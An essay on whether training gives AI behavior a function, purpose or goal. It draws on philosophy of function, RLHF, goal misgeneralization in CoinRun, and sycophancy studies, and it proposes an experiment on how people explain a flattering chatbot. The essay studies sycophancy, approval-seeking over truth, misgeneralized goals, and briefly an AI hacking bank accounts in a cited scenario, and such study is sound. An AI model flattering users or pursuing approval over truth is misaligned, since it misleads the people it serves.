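If A had earned no reward, the change would have been zero and p(A) would have stayed at 0.5. So A is now more likely because of its consequence, which makes this a consequence etiology. The reward came before the higher probability it explains, just as last week's food came before the rat's lever press today.

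But a single update can give the wrong impression. Suppose B would also have earned 1. If the system had happened to try B first, the same rule would have lowered p(A) to about 0.38. Averaged over both possibilities, the change in the logit is

p(A) × (1 − p(A)) × (reward for A − reward for B)

This is 0.25 if only A earns the reward, but 0 if both actions earn it. In the second case, a system that ends up preferring A does so by luck. The reward explains why each update happened, but not why the system came to prefer A over B.

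### Is a consequence etiology enough?

Some things persist because of their effects without having a function. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, repeats an example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse. A leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Anyone who thinks training creates functions has to explain how training differs from the leak.

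Butlin follows Nicholas Shea, who holds that natural selection and learning from feedback can each give rise to functions independently, because both build complex systems that reliably bring about certain outcomes. Butlin adds that a learning procedure always has a function of its own, because either natural selection or a designer produced it. Nothing similar is true of the leak. On this view, training a network preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects, and the preserved features have the function of producing those effects.

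*The Strangeness of Functions* (Garson 2019) treats many statements about functions as short causal explanations. Saying that the function of zebras' stripes is to deter biting flies means that zebras have stripes because stripes deter flies. Many philosophers who explain functions by selection limit their account to things that reproduce or get copied. In a later paper, Garson argues that this restriction is arbitrary. An infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one. If the piercing cry persists for this reason while other cries disappear, it has acquired a function without anything reproducing.

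Without the restriction, the hardness of rocks on a beach would have the function of resisting erosion, because hard rocks outlast soft ones. Nobody thinks it has that function, so Garson requires the competing items to belong to a population, whose members help or hinder one another by using the same resources. Two mice running for one food pellet meet this condition, but rocks don't, even when they grind against each other.

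In training, the two actions arguably meet this condition because their probabilities must add up to 1. When A's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.62, B's falls from 0.50 to 0.38. But a share of probability isn't obviously a resource in the way that food is.

The condition is harder to apply to the weights of a large network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares the random weights a network starts with to the variation in a population, and compares *gradient descent*, the usual method of adjusting them, to natural selection. But gradient descent normally adjusts one network instead of choosing among many. It also calculates which small change would help, whereas natural selection depends on useful mutations arising. If this means that weights don't form a population, Garson's condition could have the odd result that the system's actions have functions but the internal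 features that produce them don't. Butlin's version avoids this by counting learning from feedback directly.

### Learning to predict text

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn from existing text. During this *pretraining*, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words in a passage, and gradient descent then makes the actual next word more likely.

Suppose the next word can only be A or B, each with a probability of 0.5, and the passage continues with A. With the same step size, the logit rises by 0.5 and p(A) becomes about 0.62, as before. But this time A became more likely because someone had written it. The model didn't need to choose A, and A didn't need to have any effect.

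The words a pretrained model produces don't have the same kind of history as a rewarded action. A model may write "sorry for the delay" because people often write it, and people may write it because it calms annoyed readers. In that case, the calming effect shaped how people apologize, and the model copied the result. Butlin makes a similar point about a system that learns from examples to imitate a reinforcement learner. The two could behave identically, but the learner's rewards explain the imitator's behavior only because they helped produce the examples it learned from.

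A consequence etiology is more plausible for the model's internal parts. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as artificial selection and argues that a configuration of weights gets its function from helping to minimize the *loss*, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. For example, an internal pattern might distinguish riverbanks from financial banks. If the pattern improves the model's predictions and training strengthens it for that reason, it meets both of Wright's conditions. The effect that explains the pattern is better prediction, which doesn't require the model's output to change anything in the world.

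A part that helps to predict text may still have the more specific function of keeping track of something outside the text. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, works out when prediction favors this. The lowest possible loss is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor, plus an extra loss when the model's internal code fails to separate states of the world that the training text makes it useful to separate.

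In an invented example, rain and dry weather are equally likely, and the next word is always "wet" when it rains and "dust" when it is dry. A model with different internal states for rain and dry weather can predict the word perfectly. A model with the same internal state for both has to give each word a probability of 0.5, which adds one bit of loss. If the text were the same in both kinds of weather, using one state for both would add no loss. So prediction can favor internal states that track differences in the world, but only when those differences affect the text.

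*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes a real case, Othello-GPT. The model learned only from written lists of moves in the board game Othello, but it developed an internal representation of the board that helps it predict legal moves. By the same reasoning as before, that representation has a function even though the model never sees a board.

### Truth or approval?

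Coelho Mollo and Millière are mainly interested in whether a model's internal states can be about anything in the world. They argue that this requires a causal connection to the world, which can run through human writing, and a suitable history of learning or selection. Their clearest case of such a history is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which has four steps:

1. Developers give the model prompts, and it produces several answers to each.
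2. People rank the answers by standards such as honesty and helpfulness.
3. A second model learns to predict these rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the original model, using the predicted rankings as rewards.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if people reward a model for true answers, it acquires the function of producing true statements, in addition to predicting text. A false answer then fails by a standard that comes from the model's own training. In a 2026 post about the published version of their paper, they still base their most straightforward argument on this further training and are more tentative about prediction alone. They also stress that their argument doesn't imply that a model understands language or has a mind.

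Critics object that human feedback connects the model to people's judgments rather than to the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that further training redirects them toward human beliefs. In a 2026 reply, *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu contrasts these models with a frog that catches flies. If the frog's fly detector misfires, the frog goes hungry. Nothing similar happens to a language model, whose connection with the world, in Cojocariu's view, comes secondhand from the people who rate its answers.

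The feedback comes through people, but this doesn't seem to rule out a function. Selective breeding also depends on people's preferences, and most students who read about lemurs bred for large eyes accepted that the eyes had a purpose. Garson also allows that some traits get their functions through selection that involves minds, such as some forms of sexual selection.

The point about human beliefs is more serious, because raters can reward only what they take to be true. Suppose that on some topic a true answer and a confident false answer both get a reward of 1. The earlier formula then gives an average push of zero toward the true answer. Training here favors approval, and producing truth is at most a common way of getting it. This is an objection to saying that the behavior's purpose is to tell the truth. Training could still give it a purpose, because the explanation "It answers this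 way to win approval" would still have the right kind of history.

Different stages of training can also favor different behaviors. Garson accepts that a single trait can have conflicting functions. Evolution may have given the brain's reward system the function of pursuing food, while one person's experience gives it the function of pursuing cocaine. Similarly, pretraining could favor repeating a mistake that is common in text, while human feedback favors correcting it. "What is this feature for?" may then have two answers, one for each stage.

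### What if history doesn't matter?

Some philosophers don't think functions depend on a history of selection. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini base a trait's function on the regular contribution that traits of its type make to an organism's goals, by which they mean survival, development, reproduction and helping others.

They object to selection theories mainly because these theories imply that a useful new trait has no function until selection has acted on it. If a mutation lets a bacterium digest a new sugar and helps it survive straight away, they think the trait already has a function. They make the same point about a newly invented gadget. To exclude lucky accidents, they say something has a function only if it helps regularly. If a headache sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office, saving people from bombs doesn't become a function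 of headaches.

An AI system isn't an organism, so its behavior can't get a function by helping the system survive or reproduce, at least not in the sense that applies to living things. It could still have a function by helping people. A chatbot's clear explanations would have the function of helping users learn even if training had produced them by accident, and so would clear explanations from a program somebody wrote by hand. On this view, training can produce useful behavior, but the behavior has a function because it is useful.

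This is a reasonable account of what a behavior is for, but it doesn't explain why the system behaves that way. Similarly, using drinking straws as wind chimes can determine what they are for without explaining why they are the way they are. If a system's clear explanations arose by accident, they might be for helping users, but helping users wouldn't explain how they arose.

### Function, intention and goal

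People who say that a trained behavior has a purpose could be making any of three claims:

- *Function:* Training produced or kept the behavior because of a certain effect.
- *Intention:* The developers wanted the behavior to have that effect.
- *Goal:* The system itself pursues that effect.

A behavior can have a function that nobody intended. Suppose raters unknowingly give higher marks to answers that flatter them. Training then favors flattery because it wins approval, although the developers never wanted it. This is an unintended consequence etiology, like the one in which Sally enlarges her caves without knowing that visitors come for the echoes. Conversely, developers may want a model to admit when it is unsure, but never make their rewards depend on this. Those rewards then give the behavior no function, even if the model does it for some other reason.

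Garson distinguishes these two kinds of purpose as biological functions and the functions of artifacts. Some things have both, such as a dog that people use to sniff out drugs. A trained AI system is similar to the dog because people use it for their own purposes, but training has also shaped its behavior according to that behavior's effects.

Having a function doesn't mean having a goal, either. The heart has the function of pumping blood, but it isn't an agent with a goal. Butlin says the same of AlexNet, an image classifier. It learned from labeled pictures and has the function of classifying images, but its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. In his view, a system has a goal only if it learned to produce outputs partly because of what they make possible later.

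One of his examples is *Q-learning*, in which a system estimates how much reward will follow from each action. Suppose that opening a door gives no reward but leads to a prize with a reward of 10, and that all the estimates start at zero. For simplicity, the system replaces its old estimate completely after each action. The first time it takes the prize, its estimate for that action rises to 10. The next time it opens the door, it uses that 10 to update its estimate for opening the door. If it discounts later rewards by 10 percent, the new estimate is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The system will then tend to open the door even if another action gives a small immediate reward.

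Our two-action system fails this test because choosing A or B doesn't affect what it faces next. Choosing A has a function, but on Butlin's account the system has no goal. A language model that has only had pretraining also fails, because nothing it predicts during training affects the text that follows.

Chatbots trained with human feedback are harder to classify. If each reply counts as one output with one reward, training resembles the choice between A and B. If each word counts as an output, each word changes the text the model continues from, and the final reward depends on the whole sequence, so the chatbot seems to meet Butlin's condition. A model rewarded for fixing software over many steps, running programs and reading error messages, would meet it more clearly.

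Butlin says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. The essay *Optimisation* distinguishes behavior that achieves an outcome because selection favored it, as when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, from behavior that achieves an outcome because predictions guide it, as when a hacker looks for a way into a secure system. Someone who says a chatbot "wants" our approval may mean that approval shaped its behavior, or that it predicts which answer we would approve of and chooses accordingly. A history of rewards can show that approval shaped the chatbot's behavior without showing that it chooses answers by predicting our approval.

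### The agent that ran past the coin

A 2022 experiment shows how function and goal can differ. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so an agent that had learned to seek the coin would have earned the same rewards as one that had learned to go right.

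| Position of the coin | Agent that seeks the coin | Agent that goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Far right, as in training | Runs right and gets the coin | Runs right and gets the coin |
| Somewhere else | Goes to the coin | Can run past the coin to the end |

When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It could still get past the obstacles, so it hadn't lost the ability to play.

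The game rewarded the agent for touching the coin, so training favored running right only because it led there. That makes reaching the coin a good candidate for the behavior's function, and it was also what the developers intended. But the agent's behavior in the new levels suggests that reaching the coin wasn't its goal. Similarly, we probably like sweet things because sugar gave our ancestors energy, but many of us also enjoy sweet drinks with no sugar in them.

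Butlin's account leaves the ambiguity unresolved. On his view, agents have goals because they learned to produce outputs that contribute to greater reward, and in CoinRun reward came from the coin. In this sense, the agent might still have the goal of reaching the coin even when it runs past the coin, and would be failing to achieve it. This goal provides a standard for judging the agent's performance, but someone who wants to predict where it will run next needs to know what guides its behavior.

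"It runs right in order to reach the coin" can therefore correctly explain why the agent acquired the behavior but be a poor basis for predicting what it will do when the coin moves. The same problem could arise with a chatbot if true answers and answers that raters like nearly always coincide in training. To find out whether truth or raters' approval guides the chatbot, we would have to test it on questions where the two differ.

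Adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere would make training favor seeking the coin somewhat, but perhaps not enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that training for high average reward can still produce an agent with the wrong goal, because such levels may be too rare to change the average much. They also studied training to minimize the agent's worst shortfall on any level, which makes even rare levels matter. In simple grid worlds, methods based on this idea were more robust, though they didn't always work.

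## What will people say about trained systems?

Even if training can give a chatbot's behavior a purpose, people might not accept a purpose explanation of it. The experiments on caves, gophers and lemurs suggest when they would, but no study seems to have tested directly whether people judge purpose and mechanism explanations of an AI system's behavior compatible. The five predictions below are therefore untested, although studies of how people explain chatbots, robots and self-driving cars are relevant to some of them.

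### A chatbot that flatters

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a dull poem, and the chatbot replies that the user has a rare gift. During the chatbot's training, human raters compared pairs of answers, and when two answers were otherwise equally good, they usually preferred the one that flattered the user. Reinforcement learning then made the chatbot more likely to flatter. The developers wanted it to give honest feedback and didn't notice that the raters were rewarding flattery.

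The purpose explanation is that the chatbot flatters users to win approval. (Strictly, the approval came from raters, who stood in for users.) The mechanism explanation is that the chatbot's weights make words of praise likely after a user shares some work.

This history is invented, and the real one seems messier. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a weaker pattern in three sets of ratings. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred when agreeing with the user was appropriate.

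Raters may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three fairly small open models at each stage of training. After training on example conversations but before any training on people's preferences, the models were on average already about as sycophantic as the finished versions. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

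Their tests mostly measured agreement and validation. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats praise and agreement as separate behaviors, so raters could still be responsible for more of the praise. But if a chatbot mostly copied its flattery from example conversations, the raters' approval explains little of it. An experimenter can still use the invented history if participants know that the chatbot is fictional.

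### Reinforced for its effect, or a by-product?

The first prediction is that people who know that training favored flattery for its effect will keep the purpose explanation after learning the mechanism, while people who know that the flattery is a by-product will drop it. This prediction is based on Lombrozo and Carey's stories, in which students mostly rejected the purpose explanation when the feature was an accident. Because nobody intended the flattery, perhaps half to three quarters of the first group would accept the purpose explanation, as with the unintended features in those stories.

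A by-product of training can look just like a reinforced behavior. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers, one flattering and one not, and always choose the more detailed answer, picking at random when the two are equally detailed. If the flattering answer is more detailed in 60 percent of pairs, less detailed in 20 percent, and equally detailed in the other 20 percent, raters choose it 60 + 10 = 70 percent of the time. Training then makes flattery more likely, although no rater chose an answer because it was flattering.

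Now suppose the two answers are always equally detailed, and raters choose the flattering one 70 percent of the time because they like the flattery. The overall figure is the same, but here approval does explain the flattery. So telling participants that "raters preferred the flattering answers" isn't enough, because that is true in both histories.

The claim about learning the mechanism is less certain than the claim about history. Weights are more like the compound that makes an invented device translucent than like Sally's work on her caves, and Heussen found that people discounted the purposes of artifacts. Someone who knows that the raters' approval produced the weights has no reason to lose confidence in the purpose, but someone who hears only about the weights might wonder whether approval played any part.

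The closest thing to a test with a real chatbot is Yun, Taranova and Wang's *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026). They had 22 adults chat with "Day", a chatbot with hidden instructions either to explore topics in depth or to change the subject often. After about a month, the researchers showed participants Day's goals for their conversations and its notes about them. All 22 came to see the conversations differently, and 11 looked back more critically at moments when Day had seemed to adapt to them. But 16 still credited Day with adapting, and participants kept saying, for example, that Day "wanted depth".

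The researchers revealed mostly purposes, so this is not a clear case of people keeping a purpose explanation after learning the mechanism. Someone who has just read that Day was instructed to seek depth is nearly repeating the instructions when they say it wanted depth. The researchers also did not collect ratings before and after the reveal, or describe how training had shaped Day.

### "It just predicts the next word"

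The familiar remark that a language model "just predicts the next word" is a poor way to test how people respond to a mechanism, because it describes the task the model was trained to do as well as a process. A listener could take it to mean that the chatbot's real purpose is to predict text. If the listener then became less confident that the chatbot flatters users to win approval, we couldn't tell whether the mechanism or this other purpose had caused the change.

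The remark also leaves out the stage of training that matters in this example. The flattering chatbot still produces its answers word by word, but the raters' choices changed which words it is likely to produce.

Blaming the training has a similar problem. The essay *tools agents and sycophantic things* gives "it's RLHF's fault" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) as a design-stance explanation of flattery, and adds that training somehow optimizes for users' satisfaction rather than truth. That describes both a process and the effect it favored, so it is already most of a purpose explanation.

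A better mechanism explanation for an experiment would mention only working parts. For example, participants could read that certain weights raise the probability of words such as "gifted" when a message contains the user's own writing.

### Does it help to know how training works?

The second prediction is that people will accept the purpose explanation more often if they are familiar with training as a general process. Acceptance was high for natural selection, and it seemed to rise when people had read several stories about the same gopher seller.

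To test this with the chatbot, an experimenter could first describe two of its other habits, such as ending answers with a question and using bulleted lists. Training favored both habits because raters liked them, and the developers planned neither. People who read about these habits should be more willing to accept that the chatbot flatters users to win approval than people who read only about the flattery.

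Using chatbots a lot is a different kind of familiarity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users attributed more. A frequent user may know nothing about raters or rewards, so this result doesn't show whether understanding training would have any effect. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) offers a more suitable method, in which people role-play a language model's training. The paper is about persuasion, but researchers could use the same exercise before asking people about purpose.

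Learning about training could also make people more skeptical. Someone who knows that training produces many by-products might suspect that flattery is one of them. The prediction is therefore most likely to hold when participants know that the raters liked the flattery itself.

### Whose purpose is it?

The third prediction is that mentioning the developers will strengthen the purpose explanation, but people may then assign the purpose to the developers. In the stories about caves and similar objects, students were more willing to accept a purpose when the effect was intended. A participant who reads only that "a company trained this chatbot" may assume that the company wanted flattery to keep its customers. That participant would accept a different kind of purpose explanation, that the chatbot flatters users so that the company makes money.

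If the text adds that the developers never wanted flattery, this extra support should disappear. Some people might become even less willing to accept a purpose than if the text hadn't mentioned developers, because they would know that the most obvious people to have that purpose didn't have it.

How much people think about developers unprompted seems to vary. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), participants explained how much they thought chatbots control, and are responsible for, their own actions. About 31 percent placed control with the humans behind the AI, including its users. People can also easily overestimate how much developers decide. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) points out that engineers design chatbots but don't directly design the form and content of the chatbots' output.

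Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how adding a developer to a scenario changes people's judgments of who caused a harm. In their basic scenario, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty people rated how far each had caused the losses on a scale from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 80.4 and the user 42.2. A later experiment, with 159 people across two scenarios, added a developer. In the scenario closest to the original, the developer had skipped security tests, and people rated the developer about as high as the AI. Compared with an earlier group whose scenario had no developer, they rated the user much lower and the AI about the same.

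So thinking about the developer doesn't seem to make people regard the AI as a mere go-between. This gives some reason to expect that people could attribute a purpose to the company and still explain the chatbot's behavior in terms of the chatbot itself. But Carro and Lagnado asked about causes and blame for a serious harm, and the developer they described was negligent. Judgments about what flattery is for could easily differ.

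### "Why does it do that?" and "How did it come to do that?"

The fourth prediction is that "Why does it flatter people?" will prompt answers about purpose, while "How did it come to flatter people?" will prompt answers about process. Adults nearly always interpreted "why" questions about artifacts as questions about purpose.

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked 54 people to explain a car's behavior in short animations of traffic. In one animation, the car turns a corner and stops for pedestrians. The prompts included *why* the car acted as it did rather than differently, and *how* the situation had influenced it. Another 382 people then rated the explanations. Answers to the "why" prompt contained more about the car's goals and less about other road users than answers to the other prompts.

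This fits the prediction, but the wording of the "why" prompt confounds the comparison. It ended with "to reach its goal", which is a fairly open request for a purpose.

People also mixed the two kinds of explanation. Of 986 explanations, 73 percent contained at least two types, such as a goal and an outside influence. Two of the four measures behind this figure were about mechanisms, so some of these explanations may not have included a purpose. Even when people were asked only to describe what the car did, 38 percent of answers contained phrases that express purpose, such as "to let". Raters found answers to the "why" and "how" prompts about equally good. This is weak evidence that people find the two kinds compatible, because nobody rated whether a purpose and a mechanism could both be right.

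Wording could matter less for the flattering chatbot than the prediction suggests. "Raters rewarded flattery" describes how the habit arose, but it also identifies which effect of flattery explains the habit, so it partly answers both questions.

Flattery is also a fault, and people who ask "why" about a fault often want to know its cause. Someone who asks why a printer leaves streaks wants to know what went wrong, not what the streaks are for. Joo and colleagues asked about features that seem to be there for a reason, such as the holes in a baking tool. If people regard flattery as a defect, many of them may hear "Why does it flatter people?" as a question about its cause. An experiment should therefore also include a welcome habit, such as explaining difficult words.

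### Does the chatbot want approval?

The fifth prediction is that people can accept the purpose explanation without believing that the chatbot wants anything. Students who read about natural selection accepted a purpose for the lemurs' eyes without thinking that the lemurs had wanted large ones. Likewise, the function of flattery could be to win approval even if approval isn't the chatbot's goal. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between "as-if" descriptions of an AI system's goals and the question of whether it really has intentions.

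A chatbot is a harder case than a lemur's eyes because it talks and can say that it wants to help. Still, people seem reluctant to attribute intentions to chatbots on questionnaires. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to one of four groups. Three groups watched a video of about five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched nothing. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

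"Having intentions" belonged to a set of capacities, mostly emotional ones, whose average rating was only 1.75. People who watched the companion video rated this set 2.15 on average, compared with 1.62 for everyone else. The machine video, which explained how the models generate text, had no detectable effect on beliefs about mental capacities. A second experiment with 604 people, nine months later, gave similar results for the videos.

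This study comes closest to testing whether learning a mechanism changes what people believe about a chatbot's goals. It could have missed an effect, because average ratings were already so near the bottom of the scale that the machine video could hardly have lowered them, and because all three videos included a short account of how models learn from data. Nobody judged a purpose explanation, so someone could have given "having intentions" the lowest rating and still accepted that a chatbot flatters users to win approval.

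People describe machines in terms of goals and thoughts much more readily than these ratings suggest. In a study by Gyevnar and colleagues, half of the people who wrote explanations read that the car was self-driving, and they mentioned its goals about as often as those who thought a person was driving. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) reports that the human-like explanations people expected from robots were mostly about what the robot perceived, wanted or thought, and very rarely about its feelings or choices.

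Some people hold both attitudes at once. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes people who had set up their own AI companions and knew how they had done it, but still experienced the companions as having their own perspectives. One said she knew that AI has no consciousness, but that hers felt more like "a being with a soul".

When a participant says that the chatbot "wants" approval, this is weak evidence that they believe it has a goal. It would be more concrete to ask them what the chatbot would do if flattery stopped working. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the psychologist Fritz Heider thought that intentional action is recognizable by its *equifinality*, meaning that someone who intends a result will reach it by whatever route is available. A person who thinks that approval is the chatbot's goal should therefore expect it to try something else, such as jokes,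 while a person who accepts only the function has no reason to expect this.

### An experiment

Researchers could test most of these predictions together by having everyone read the same conversation, in which the chatbot flatters a user. *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots* (Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that similarly keeps a simulated robot's behavior the same while describing it in terms of mental states, purposes or mechanisms.

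The experiment would vary three things:

- *History.* Raters preferred flattery even when both answers were equally detailed, or they cared only about detail and the flattery came along with it.
- *Developers.* The text doesn't mention them, says only that they trained the chatbot, or adds that they never wanted it to flatter anyone.
- *Question.* Participants answer "Why does it flatter users?" or "How did it come to flatter users?"

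That makes 12 groups. The text would describe the raters' choices and let participants infer the purpose. They would rate how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that the chatbot flatters users because flattery wins approval, and how well "to win approval" answers their question. Half of each group would then read about the weights, and the other half would read an irrelevant passage of the same length. Everyone would give both ratings again, then say whether the two explanations can both be right, whose purpose the flattery serves and whether the chatbot wants approval.

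Asking people to rate likelihood and the quality of the answer separately would show whether learning about the weights had only changed how they interpreted the question.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| History protects the purpose | When raters liked the flattery itself, confidence falls more after the text about weights than after the irrelevant passage. |
| Familiarity helps | In a separate comparison, people who first read about two similar habits accept the purpose no more often. |
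| Developers strengthen the purpose | Mentioning them has no effect, even on people who assume that they wanted flattery. |
| The question matters | "To win approval" is as good an answer to "How did it come to...?" as to "Why...?" |
| A function isn't a want | Nearly everyone who accepts the purpose also expects the chatbot to seek approval in other ways. |

The comparison in the first row is the most important. People who know that the flattery was a by-product should have little confidence in the purpose from the start, so their ratings can't fall much.

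If changes in the likelihood ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting an extra fall of 5 points with 80 percent power would take 2 × (2.8 × 20 / 5)² ≈ 251 people for each of the two passages. The 2.8 combines the usual 5 percent significance level with the 80 percent power. Testing both histories with equal numbers would take about 1,000 people in total. A result of no difference would still be informative, because the 95 percent confidence interval would extend only about 3.5 points either way.
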